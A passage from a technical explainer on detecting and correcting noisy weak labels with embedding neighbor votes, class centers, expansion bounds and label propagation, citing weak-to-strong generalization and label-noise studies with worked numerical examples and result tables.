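
Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same problem in data with no added distraction. They used LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another, uncorrelated with it, for political stance, much like the two labelings of the exam answers. The prompt told Llama 3.1 8B which of the two to judge. Most methods found the political stance in either case, so they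 did well on stance and badly on correctness. The methods included a probe trained with true labels on an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Combining several methods helped only partly.

An important difference is that these methods have no labels for the task, whereas a neighbor vote has weak ones. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked a model to judge which of two poems was better without telling it about the preference. The paper reports that its method did no better than random guessing. A language model can easily represent whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the input indicated that this was the criterion. Labels would have indicated it, even with 20% errors.

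A neighbor vote also isn't limited to one feature. In Farquhar and colleagues' plots, the reviews form a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group, and each contains a fainter division by sentiment. A method that makes only two clusters can capture only one of these splits. But a positive review that ends in "Banana" could have neighbors that are also positive and also end in "Banana", and then the vote on its sentiment would be right.

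Voting by neighbors can fail when many features affect distance in the embedding more than the concept does. Suppose neighbors have to match on several unrelated yes/no features before they match on truth. Among 10,000 answers, three such features produce 8 groups of about 1,250. Each group contains about 625 answers with the same truth value, so an answer can easily have ten neighbors that share its truth value. Ten features produce 1,024 groups of about ten answers each. An answer's ten nearest neighbors are then roughly its whole group, half of them true and half false, so the vote on truth is close to chance. With ten million answers, the groups would be large enough again. The vote can therefore fail for a low-ranking concept in a small dataset but work in a very large one.

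### Readable by a probe but invisible in the distances

Distances count every entry of an embedding equally, which helps explain why linear classifiers beat WANN on the same image embeddings. The gap can be much larger. Suppose one entry of an embedding is +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and 1,000 other entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, reflecting properties such as subject, wording and length. A probe that uses only the first entry is always right. But a difference in truth value adds only 4 to the squared distance between two answers, while the other entries add about 2,000. Among 10,000 answers, only about 55% of an answer's ten nearest neighbors would share its truth value.

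Real networks may give concepts very unequal space in this way. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input. The easy feature was determined by a weighted sum of the inputs, and the hard one required a more complicated calculation. The layer just before the output had to represent both, and the network used them in the same way, but the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%. This matters for neighbors because the average squared distance between two randomly chosen examples is exactly twice the total variance. A feature with 5% of the variance therefore accounts for 5% of the average squared distance, however important it is to the network's output.

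The effect grows with the number of easy features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment that combined one hard feature, whether a sum is odd or even, with one to four easy ones. With few easy features, the examples clustered clearly by both hard and easy features. With three or four, the hard feature moved down to the fifth or sixth principal component, and its clusters became difficult to see. Whether an answer is true may well be a hard feature, because it depends on how the question and the answer fit together, while the subject is often obvious from a few words.

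Chen and colleagues ran experiments on real tasks. For each task, they combined several weak sources, such as hand-written rules, into one set of weak labels. The table compares the scores of those labels, a k-NN classifier that uses them, and a k-NN classifier and a linear layer that use a small set of hand labels. All the classifiers use the same embeddings, from GPT-3 for text and CLIP for video.

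| Task | Combined weak labels | k-NN, weak labels | k-NN, hand labels | Linear layer, hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments | 83.6 | 72.8 | 91.2 | 94.4 |
| Weather tweets | 78.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Spouses | 47.0 | 16.9 | 21.6 | 15.7 |
| Basketball videos | 27.9 | 33.3 | 64.4 | 79.3 |
| TV commercials | 88.4 | 84.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Tennis rallies | 82.0 | 83.0 | 73.2 | 83.1 |

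(The first two rows are accuracies and the others F1 scores, all out of 100.)

With hand labels, the linear layer beat k-NN by 15 points on basketball and 10 on tennis, so those embeddings contain information about the concept that the distances between them mostly don't reflect. k-NN did better on weather tweets and spouses, though both classifiers did badly on spouses. With weak labels, k-NN scored lower than those labels in four of the six tasks.

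### A guarantee that depends on smoothness

Chen and colleagues' own method, Liger, uses the same embeddings and beats the combined weak labels in all six tasks, scoring 95.0 against 83.6 on spam, for example. It uses neighborhoods more cautiously than a vote does. Liger divides the embedding space into a few parts and estimates each weak source's accuracy in each part from how often the sources agree with one another. If a source gives an example no label, Liger copies that source's label from the nearest example it did label, but only within a set distance r. Chen and colleagues chose the number of parts and the distances using the hand-labeled examples.

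Their error bound shows what the method needs from the embedding. The part of the error that comes from treating each region as uniform is at most

2 · d_C · (K_y + m·K_λ + m·K_λ,0)

Here d_C is the average diameter of a part and m is the number of sources. Like the Lipschitz constant L in the consistency theorems, K_y limits how fast the probability of the true label can change across the embedding space. The other two constants do the same for how each source votes and how often it gives a label. As with the algebra solutions, K_y would be small if the label were the subject of the exam answers and large if it were whether they are true. Making the parts smaller reduces d_C but leaves fewer examples for estimating each source's accuracy, so using more parts can't fully make up for an unsuitable embedding.

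A second result concerns the borrowed labels. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is a coin flip and 0.8 means that 90% of labels are right. If a source has accuracy a on the examples it labels itself, its accuracy on borrowed labels is at least

a − (1 + β) · M(r)

where β is the source's accuracy near places where the true label changes, and M(r) limits how often an example that the source has labeled lies within r of an unlabeled one with a different true label. Take a = β = 0.8. If M(r) = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.62, so at least 81% of borrowed labels are right. If M(r) = 0.4, it falls to 0.08, or 54%, even though the source is exactly as good as before.

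The video results agree with the theory. On the basketball task, Chen and colleagues compared CLIP with two other image models and with raw pixels, and measured how often the true label changes within a given distance. CLIP was the smoothest and gave Liger its best score. But measuring smoothness this way requires true labels, so a user needs some to check whether the guarantee is meaningful for a particular concept.

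### Measuring the dependence on a trusted set

A few hundred expert labels are enough for a rough estimate of d. The most direct method is to draw 150 examples at random, find each one's nearest neighbor in the full dataset, and have an expert label all 300 in random order. The share of pairs whose labels match estimates 1 − d, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the share is 80%.

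This share should be compared with chance. If a fraction p of the examples belongs to one of two classes, two unrelated examples share a class with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% for equal classes but 82% when one class makes up 90% of the data, so 82% agreement is a good result for balanced truth labels but no better than chance for a dataset with 10% harmful replies. Dividing the excess over chance by the largest possible excess makes datasets comparable. An agreement of 90% then scores (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80 on the balanced data and (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44 on the unbalanced data.

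The second measurement is the accuracy of a linear probe on the same expert labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a standard procedure of taking the activations at each text's last token, training a classifier on four fifths of the examples, and testing it on the rest. The paper repeats this for every layer and several stages of pretraining, but mainly reports results for the final layer.

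With 300 examples split into fifths, each test set has 60, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. Testing on each fifth in turn makes better use of the labels. With 4,096 embedding entries, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels for the 240 training examples, including random ones, so only accuracy on held-out examples counts. Even that can be too low, because 240 examples may not be enough for the probe to find the right direction. Placing both members of a neighbor pair in the same fifth keeps near-duplicates of training examples out of the test set.

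If the probe is right 90% of the time but only 55% of neighbor pairs agree in a balanced dataset, the strong model represents the concept but its distances don't reflect it. A neighbor vote in that embedding will do little, but the user can check the weak labels with the probe or search for neighbors using only the direction the probe found. Both options require training, but only on trusted labels. Neighbors can also agree while the probe fails, for example when each class consists of many scattered clusters that no single weighted sum separates. The neighbor vote is then the better choice. If both measurements are near chance, the next things to try are another layer, another model or more trusted labels, because these tests cannot prove that the concept is absent.

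Both measurements assume that the expert can label the examples correctly, but there may be no such expert for the million lines of code that no person can judge. Farquhar and colleagues make the same objection to supervised probes. A user could measure on easier examples, such as short programs, but the neighbors of a short program may be alike in whether they work, while the neighbors of a long one are alike only in what they are for.

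## Wrong labels that cluster and right labels that stand alone

A neighbor vote can fail even when the embedding represents the concept. A labeler may make the same mistake on a group of similar examples, so most of the nearby labels are wrong. A correct label may also belong to an example with few others of its class nearby.

### The same noise rate, scattered and concentrated

Suppose a weak model labels 10,000 replies "harmful" or "safe" and gets 1,000 of them wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, a reply has on average one wrong label among its ten neighbors. Six or more of the ten are wrong in only about one neighborhood in 7,000, so a neighbor vote finds nearly every mistake.

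Now suppose that all 1,000 mistakes lie in one region of 1,200 replies, or 12% of the data. The region might contain safe replies about medicine doses, which the weak model usually labels "harmful". There, 83% of the labels are wrong, and a typical vote is eight to two for "harmful". The vote confirms nearly all of the wrong labels and flags nearly all of the 200 right ones. Clusterability holds perfectly here, because every reply in the region is truly safe.

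The table shows the effect of spreading the same 1,000 mistakes over larger regions. It assumes that each example has ten neighbors of the same true class from the same part of the data, and that ties are broken at random.

| Share of the data containing all the errors | Labels wrong there | Wrong labels flagged (of 1,000) | Right labels flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 999 | 8 | >0.99 |
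| 40% | 25% | 951 | 147 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 40% | 733 | 400 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 50% | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 67% | 145 | 428 | 0.18 |
| 12% | 83% | 9 | 198 | 0.01 |

With more than two classes, the errors also have to concentrate on one wrong class. If the 83% were spread evenly over nine wrong classes, each would get about 9% of the votes and the right class 17%, so the right label would still tend to win.

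The noise estimate fails along with the vote. In the 12% case, only 3.3% of neighbor pairs disagree, which the formula for pairs converts to a noise rate of 1.7%. That estimate would be nearly right if the 1,200 replies were truly harmful, because the same embeddings and labels would then contain only 200 mistakes, a noise rate of 2%. Nobody can tell these two situations apart without true labels.

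Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a similar result for students that learn a linear function of a fixed representation. They construct two cases with the same inputs and weak labels but opposite true answers. A student trained on one weak supervisor's labels has a mean squared error 3 lower than the supervisor's in one case and 1 higher in the other. In one of the two cases, any procedure without true labels will therefore be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps.

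Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, measured how concentrating wrong labels among similar images affects neural networks. They changed 20% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they chose the images at random, a network trained on these labels still classified nearly 100% of test images correctly. When they relabeled whole groups of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%.

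They created those groups by embedding the images with a network trained on the correct labels, splitting each class into clusters, and giving every image in one cluster the same wrong label. A test image's neighbors are then almost all mislabeled or almost all correctly labeled, so accuracy is about 1 minus the noise rate, and a larger neighborhood doesn't help. With scattered errors, the networks stayed accurate until almost 50% of labels were wrong if all the mistakes in a class went to one other class, and until almost 90% if they were spread evenly across classes. A real labeler's mistakes are probably less concentrated than these, but even partial concentration matters, as it did in Dang and colleagues' tests on web search results.

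### Why a weak model repeats its mistakes

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a weak model's labeling errors depend entirely on the input, not on chance, because the model gives some inputs the wrong label every time. If it misses something in one input, it will probably miss it in similar ones too.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) turns this into a simple model. Each input has easy features and hard features, and the weak model can't use the hard ones:

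f_weak([x_easy, x_hard]) = f_weak([x_easy, 0])

A weak model gives the same label to two inputs with the same easy features, however much their hard features differ. In film reviews, for example, the easy feature might be the literal meaning of the words and the hard one sarcasm. The model would then label "Brilliant, two hours I'll never get back" positive, along with hundreds of reviews like it.

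A vote catches these mistakes only if the strong model's embedding places the sarcastic reviews among sincere complaints, which the weak model labels correctly. If the embedding mostly reflects wording, the sarcastic reviews lie among sincere praise, whose labels are correctly "positive", and the vote keeps the wrong label. If it groups sarcastic complaints together, they all carry the same wrong label, so the vote keeps that label. The strong model must therefore not only recognize sarcasm but also embed the examples that the weak model gets wrong near examples of the same true class that the weak model gets right.

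Several experiments compare a weak model's errors with random ones, but they measure the effect on training, not how closely the errors cluster. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. In one set they flipped the labels of random examples. In others they flipped the labels of the longest texts, the shortest texts, or the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident. The strong students' results varied widely between these sets. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to learn its errors, while those trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training.

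*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) similarly compared labels from BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image-text model, with labels containing random errors at the same rate. On PCAM, a set of tissue images in two classes, 27.2% of the labels were wrong, and students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.11 lower than students trained on labels with random errors. On ISIC 2019, a set of skin images in eight classes, the gap was about 0.19 with 100 or fewer true labels and 0.075 with 1,000. But on a set of chest X-rays, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had the higher AUROC, by 0.027 to 0.044.

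The chest X-ray result shows that errors from a model are not always worse than random ones. Li and Cai offer a reason why equal error rates can do unequal harm. In their setting, a student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that its representation can express. In their example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 when the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what it can represent, and 6 when that part lies inside.

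### The expansion condition

Lang and colleagues ask when a strong student will correct a weak labeler's mistakes. Their answer is a condition called expansion, which applies to one true class at a time:

1. Take the examples of that class that the weak labeler has labeled. Divide them into a good set, with right labels, and a bad set, with wrong ones. The bad set's share is α, which must be below 1/2.
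2. Decide what counts as a neighbor. It could be any example within some distance in an embedding space, or any paraphrase of a text.
3. Train the student on the weak labels. Call it robust at an example if it gives the example and all of its neighbors the same label.
4. Take the good examples on which the student is both right and robust. The student must also be right on their neighbors in the bad set, because it gives those neighbors the same label.
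5. Compare two shares, namely how much of the good set this group contains and how much of the bad set its neighbors make up. Expansion holds with constant c if the second share is always more than c times the first. This must be true for every group that a student of this kind could produce, apart from groups below a minimum size q.

If c is large, the student's right answers reach many of the wrongly labeled examples. A student that copied every weak label would have to give different labels to many pairs of neighbors, so it couldn't be robust. The theorem makes this precise:

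true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α / (1 − 2α)) · (share of examples where the student is not robust)

The disagreement and the minimum size q must also stay below certain limits. Suppose the weak labeler is wrong on 20% of a class, and a student that is robust everywhere disagrees with 20% of the labeler's labels. With c = 1, the student's true error is at most 10%, half the labeler's. With c = 2/3, the bound is 20%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. As c approaches 0, the bound rises to 40%.

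The replies about medicine doses show how the condition fails. Suppose 5,000 replies are truly safe, so α is 0.2, and 3,800 of the 4,000 correctly labeled replies lie outside the region. A student can be right on all 3,800 and copy the weak labels inside the region. Those 3,800 replies make up 95% of the good set, but none is a neighbor of a mislabeled reply, so c is 0.

Expansion relies on the student predicting the same class for neighboring examples and on most labels in the class being right. Right labels don't have to be the majority in every neighborhood. If a wrongly labeled example has one correctly labeled neighbor and nine wrongly labeled ones, a majority vote among them gives the wrong label. But a student that is right on the correctly labeled neighbor, and robust there, will also be right on the example.

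Real models are unlikely to be fully robust, so Lang and colleagues prove a version for students that give most examples the same label as most of their neighbors. This version also requires the expansion to be robust, meaning that it can't depend on a small fraction of the connections between neighbors.

### Checking expansion on film reviews

Checking every possible subset of a dataset for expansion takes too much computation. The theorem requires expansion only for the groups that a student could produce, and Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample can then give a reliable estimate. The gap between the sample's expansion and the true value shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Finding the group with the smallest expansion is still too hard, so they train five students on different random subsets and report the smallest value among them. That value can be too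 high, since another student might produce a smaller one.

They tested this on IMDB film reviews with a very crude weak labeler. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gives no label. It labeled 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a sentence-embedding model.

The neighbors were paraphrases. For example, a negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden" gets the wrong label. A paraphrasing model rewrote such reviews without the misleading word or its opposite, and GPT-4 then inserted the opposite word to produce a neighbor with the right label.

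| Measurement | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels that are wrong (α) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the weak labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's true error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

(The student's errors are the worst of the five runs. The bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem and leave out the term for examples where the student is not robust.)

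The bound predicted correction for negative reviews, where the student's error was less than half the labeler's. It predicted no correction for positive reviews, where the student averaged 69.1% accuracy over the five runs, compared with 67.1% for the weak labels. The runs varied by more than that difference, and the worst was slightly less accurate than the weak labels.

The student's accuracy depended on how the reviews were represented. A student given only which words a review contained copied the weak labels exactly and was right on 50.1% of all test reviews. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8%, compared with 89.4% when trained on true labels.

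This is encouraging evidence from one small experiment, but users couldn't run the same test on unlabeled data. Separating good examples from bad ones requires true labels, and Lang and colleagues also used a model trained on true labels to check that each paraphrase kept its class. Their neighbors were generated paraphrases, whereas the nearest reviews in an embedding space may have quite different labels.

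### Right labels without company

An isolated example can lose the vote even if every label in the dataset is right. If a class has only five members, at most four of an example's ten nearest neighbors can come from its own class, and the other six can outvote them. The same can happen to a small group within a large class. Eight harmful replies written in an unusual dialect may lie among hundreds of safe replies in that dialect, because the embedding reflects the dialect more strongly than the harm.

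Right labels can also disagree with their neighbors near a class boundary. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 replies lie so close to the boundary between "harmful" and "safe" that their neighbors are evenly mixed. The vote then flags about half of the right labels among these replies. With scattered errors in 10% of the labels, this lowers the detector's precision from 99% to about 78%.

Methods that don't use neighbors have the same difficulty. *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2022) reports that when classifiers are trained on data with a few common classes and many rare ones, the losses of wrongly labeled images overlap heavily with those of rare-class images. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) warns that cleaning a dataset is likely to fail on rare examples when most of their few labels are wrong.

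In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) measured how many such examples several filters remove. They altered TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, so that they knew which images were hard to classify and which had wrong labels. In one version, the rarest classes had one sixteenth as many images as the most common. In another, they modified images to lie closer to the boundary between classes. About 20% of the labels were wrong in both versions.

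The table shows four of the seven filters compared. "Hard images kept" is the share of correctly labeled images that each filter kept among the rarest classes or those moved closest to the boundary.

| Filter | Rare classes: wrong labels removed | Hard images kept | Test accuracy | Boundary: wrong labels removed | Hard images kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy during training, cut at the median | 88% | 0.3% | 25.3% | 99% | 59% | 49.1% |
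| Loss during training, automatic cutoff | 52% | 12% | 30.3% | 97% | 70% | 50.7% |
| Prediction error and distance to an adaptive class center | 30% | 73% | 32.1% | 38% | 67% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy during training and distance to a fixed class center | 46% | 61% | 34.9% | 68% | 77% | 49.8% |

The first filter removed about half of the dataset although only a fifth of the labels were wrong, so it inevitably discarded many correctly labeled images. It kept more than half of those near the boundary but almost none of those in the rarest classes.

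A cleaner dataset didn't always produce a better classifier. With rare classes, 95% of the labels were right after the first filter, but a network trained on that data reached only 25.3% accuracy. After the third filter, 77% of the labels were right, slightly fewer than the 80% in the unfiltered data, yet the network reached 32.1%. The test images were balanced across classes, so losing images from the rare ones hurt accuracy. Near the boundary, where the filters lost fewer hard images, removing more wrong labels mostly went with higher accuracy.

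All of these filters track a network as it trains on the noisy labels, so the percentages don't apply to a neighbor vote in frozen embeddings, though a vote can discard rare examples for similar reasons.

### Class centers and separate cutoffs

Forouzesh and Thiran's filter, the fourth in the table, uses the distance between an image's embedding and the average embedding of all images with the same recorded label, measured when the network first reaches 50% training accuracy. This distance rose with the amount of label noise but not with how hard the images were. A rare class has its own center, so its members don't have to outnumber nearby images from other classes. But the center of a class with several separate clusters may lie far from all of them, a case that a neighbor vote handles well.

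On a version of CIFAR-10 in which people mislabeled about 9% of the images, this filter estimated the error rate at 10%. A network trained on the images it kept reached 89.9% accuracy. The next best filter gave 89.4%, and removing the half of the images with the highest loss gave 85.5%.

*Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) also replaces loss with distance, and reports that this identifies right labels more accurately in both common and rare classes. Because its method fits two groups to the distances, one for right labels and one for wrong ones, it may flag some examples even when no labels are wrong.

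Separate cutoffs for each class, as in SimiFeat-R, also protect rare classes, but only if the estimated error rate for each class is about right. That estimate comes from disagreement among neighbors, which also rises when right labels are isolated. The isolation that makes members of a rare class lose votes may therefore also give the class too high a cutoff.

### What human review can add

Human review can protect isolated examples, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues recommend it. It helps much less with clustered errors if reviewers see only the flagged labels. In the example with 1,000 errors in 12% of the data, the detector flags 207 labels. A reviewer who checked them all would find about nine errors, and the other 991 or so would stay in the dataset.

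*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labeled documents, describes this kind of problem in a real dataset. Nobody had specified the boundaries between some categories, so the same errors recur in the training, validation and test data. Confident learning failed because the model learned the mistaken convention and was confident in the wrong labels. The audit concludes that human review was needed to establish the error rate. Frozen embeddings would not learn the convention, but a neighbor vote would still follow it because the neighbors' labels do.

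Reviewers can detect this kind of failure by checking some of the unflagged labels. In the example, about 10% of these labels are wrong, so a random sample of 30 contains at least one error 96% of the time. Reviewers can also locate the errors by dividing the embeddings into groups and checking a few labels from each. With 50 groups of similar size, checking five labels per group would take 250 checks. About six groups would fall in the bad region, and in each of those, at least three of the five labels would be wrong about 96% of the time.

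Li and Cai give a theoretical reason to expect that a few true labels can be enough for some decisions. In their setting, the number of true labels needed to decide how much to trust each of m weak supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student's representation is.

A flagged label that turns out to be right may belong to an isolated example, or it may be one of the few right labels in a cluster of errors. To find out which, a reviewer can check two or three of the neighbors that outvoted it. If their labels are right, the example is isolated and its label should stay. If they are wrong, the reviewer should check the rest of the cluster, including the labels that the detector did not flag.

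## Correcting labels by spreading them over a neighbor graph

A neighbor vote uses only the labels of an example's immediate neighbors, and wrong labels count as much as right ones. Label propagation connects all the examples in a graph and repeatedly adjusts each example's score toward its neighbors' scores. Because the neighbors' scores are also changing, examples further away in the graph influence the result too. At the end, every example has a new label.

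### Building the graph and updating the scores

The graph comes from the same embeddings as a neighbor vote.

1. Find each example's k nearest neighbors and draw an edge to each of them.
2. Give each edge a weight that rises with similarity. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *NGC*, use the cosine similarity and set negative values to zero. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Semi-supervised Learning for Data Labeling and Quality Evaluation*, use e^(similarity/0.01) for CIFAR-10. This rule gives a neighbor with a similarity of 0.90 less than 1% of the weight of one with 0.95.
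3. Make the edges run both ways, because A can be one of B's nearest neighbors without B being one of A's. One option is to keep an edge if either example lists the other, and a stricter one is to require both.
4. Divide each weight W_ij by √(d_i · d_j), where d_i is the total weight of example i's edges. The results form the matrix S.

Step 4 limits the influence of hubs. If every edge starts with a weight of 1, an edge between two examples with ten edges each ends up with a weight of 0.1, while an edge between one of them and a hub with 2,000 edges ends up with 0.007.

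The matrix Y holds the recorded labels, with one row per example and one column per class. Each row has a 1 for the example's label and 0 everywhere else. The scores F start out equal to Y, and each round updates them:

F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y

The first term brings in the neighbors' current scores and the second brings back the recorded labels. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much each counts. With enough rounds, the scores settle at

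F = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y

where I is the identity matrix. Each example then gets the class with its highest score. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues introduced this version in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (2003). The final scores are also the ones that minimize

(α/2) · Σ_ij W_ij · ‖F_i/√d_i − F_j/√d_j‖² + (1 − α) · Σ_i ‖F_i − Y_i‖²

The first sum is large when linked examples have different scores, and the second is large when scores depart from the recorded labels.

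For 50,000 examples, the inverse in the closed form would have 2.5 billion entries. With k = 10, S has at most a million nonzero entries, so repeating the update takes much less computation. Bai and colleagues run 20 rounds. Wu and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method, which finds the final scores without computing the inverse.

### One odd label among four

Suppose four replies, A, B, C and D, form a path with edges A–B, B–C and C–D, each of weight 1. All four replies are safe. Since there are only two classes, one number can represent each label, with +1 for "safe" and −1 for "harmful". The recorded labels are +1, +1, −1 and +1, so C's label is wrong. A and D have one edge each, and B and C have two, so the entries of S are 0.71 for A–B and C–D and 0.5 for B–C.

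A plain vote would correct C, because both of its neighbors have the label "safe", but propagation with α = 0.5 does not. The first update gives C a score of 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.71) − 0.5 = +0.10. The same update also lowers B's score to 0.60 and D's to 0.15, because C's label is "harmful". C therefore gets less support in the second round, and its score drops to −0.30. The score settles at −0.16, so C keeps its wrong label. With α = 0.9, C's score settles at +0.34 and the label flips.

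| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Final score, α = 0.5 | +0.76 | +0.73 | −0.16 | +0.44 |
| Final score, α = 0.9 | +0.44 | +0.53 | +0.34 | +0.32 |

On this graph, C's label flips once α exceeds about 0.62.

The final scores add up contributions from paths of every length, with paths of t steps weighted by (1 − α)α^t. An example's own label therefore starts with a weight of 50% at α = 0.5 but only 10% at α = 0.9. The average path has α/(1 − α) steps, which is one step at α = 0.5 and nine at α = 0.9. A low α keeps the result close to the weak labels, while a high α relies more on the embedding to link only examples that belong together. The weak labels alone aren't enough to choose α, but it can be tuned on a small trusted set.

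### Holding trusted labels fixed

An earlier version, from Zhu and Ghahramani (2002), uses only trusted labels. It fixes the scores of the examples that have them and gives every other example the weighted average of its neighbors' scores. If an expert has labeled A safe and D harmful, B settles at +1/3 and C at −1/3, whatever their weak labels were.

Bai and colleagues tested this approach on CIFAR, using embeddings from a pretrained vision transformer that they trained further on the CIFAR images without labels. With true labels for 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or about five per class, accuracy on new images was 97.0%, compared with 98.45% for a weighted neighbor vote with all the true labels. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 83.9% with true labels for 10% of the images and 89.58% with all of them.

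Iscen, Tolias and colleagues (2019), in *Graph convolutional networks for learning with few clean and many noisy labels*, used a few trusted images to judge a much larger number of doubtful ones. Each of 311 ImageNet classes had between 1 and 20 trusted images. They added Flickr photographs whose text contained the class name, so a class such as "black widow" could include photographs of both the spider and the superhero. They built a separate graph for each class and propagated from the trusted images with α = 0.9. They then represented each class by an average embedding in which each Flickr image was weighted by its score.

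The table shows how often the right class was among the five whose average embeddings were most similar to a test image.

| Images used | 1 trusted | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 45.3% | 57.1% | 69.3% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Plus all Flickr images, equally weighted | 56.1% | 56.4% | 57.1% | 57.7% | 58.7% |
| Plus Flickr images, weighted by similarity | 49.8% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 71.2% |
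| Plus Flickr images, weighted by propagation | 62.6% | 67.0% | 74.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |

Propagation helped most when trusted images were scarce, adding 17 points with one trusted image per class and nothing with twenty. It also beat the similarity weights by 6 to 13 points, but the graph may not explain the whole gap. The similarity weight was (1 + cosine)/2, so an image with a cosine of 0 to the trusted images still got half the weight of a perfect match, while propagation gives nothing to an image with no path to a trusted one. A steeper similarity weight would have been a stronger baseline.

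Iscen and colleagues' own method trains a small neural network on the same graph to tell trusted images from Flickr images. With one trusted image, it reached 67.8%. A version without the graph reached 63.6%, still slightly better than propagation. With five trusted images, propagation beat both.

The embeddings came from a network trained on other ImageNet classes, which are mostly objects. On Places365, a collection of scenes, propagation from one trusted image gave 39.6%, worse than the 44.0% from using every Flickr image equally. The embeddings also failed to capture the ImageNet class "muzzle". About 94% of its 980 Flickr images were irrelevant, and most of those showed firearms or animals without a muzzle. Iscen and colleagues' network gave the irrelevant images a higher average weight (0.30) than the relevant ones (0.18).

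### Starting from weak labels

Zhu and Ghahramani's version ignores weak labels. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, keep the trusted labels fixed but also use a weak estimate h_i, between 0 and 1, for every example. Their scores minimize

½ · [Σ_ij w_ij · (f_i − f_j)² + μ · Σ_i (f_i − h_i)²]

A larger μ keeps the scores closer to the weak estimates, so μ works in the opposite direction to α.

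Their error bound shows how the two sources of information combine. For a group of n examples that are all the same number of steps from a trusted label, the bound depends on

c = (s + μ·n·a) / (C + μ·n)

where a is the average error of the weak estimates, C is the total weight of the edges that lead back toward the trusted labels, and s is the total weight of the edges to examples of the other class. Suppose 100 examples have 300 edges leading back and 30 edges to the other class, each of weight 1, and 20% of their weak labels are wrong. With μ = 0, c is 0.10, and with a very large μ it is 0.20. With μ = 1, it is 50/400, or 0.125. A larger μ has the further benefit of reducing the influence of errors in groups that are more steps away. If the graph and the weak labels are about equally reliable, Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on the weak labels. Estimating s and a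 usually takes some true labels.

They tested this on four yes/no tasks with 100 true labels each. Simple rules produced the weak labels, and a tool called Snorkel combined them into one estimate per example. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on the resulting labels.

| Source of the training labels | YouTube spam | SMS spam | Basketball videos | Chemical–disease links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
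| Propagation from true labels only | 82.0% | 94.3% | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| Combined weak labels | 87.4% | 96.2% | 82.1% | 68.0% |
| Propagation from the combined weak labels | 88.3% | 96.8% | 83.1% | 67.6% |
| Propagation from each rule's labels separately | 90.3% | 96.3% | 83.1% | 68.1% |

Propagating only the true labels did worse than the combined weak labels on all four tasks. Propagating the combined weak labels changed accuracy by at most about one point. In the last row, each rule's label is an extra node, connected to its example by an edge whose weight is the rule's estimated accuracy. This gained almost three points on YouTube comments but little elsewhere.

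The gains were small partly because the graphs had few edges. Propagation from the true labels reached only 12% of the YouTube comments, 9% of the text messages and 2% of the chemical–disease examples, because the rest had no path to a labeled example. With more edges, propagation would reach more examples, but the graphs would probably also link more examples from different classes.

Bai and colleagues also started from doubtful labels, adding random errors to CIFAR's. They left out the (1 − α)Y term, so nothing pulls an unverified example back to its recorded label. Without trusted labels, repeating this update indefinitely would put every example in a connected part of the graph in the same class. They prevented this by stopping after 20 rounds, so the number of rounds limits the smoothing in place of α.

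With half of the labels wrong, a neighbor vote using the propagated labels reached 97.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 85.5% on CIFAR-100, 1 and 4 points below the results with correct labels. Propagation reduced the share of wrong labels at noise levels below 80% but increased it at 90%. If the errors are spread evenly over ten classes, failure at 90% noise is unavoidable because the right label is no more common than any wrong one, so the labels carry no information.

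### Removing untrusted examples from the graph

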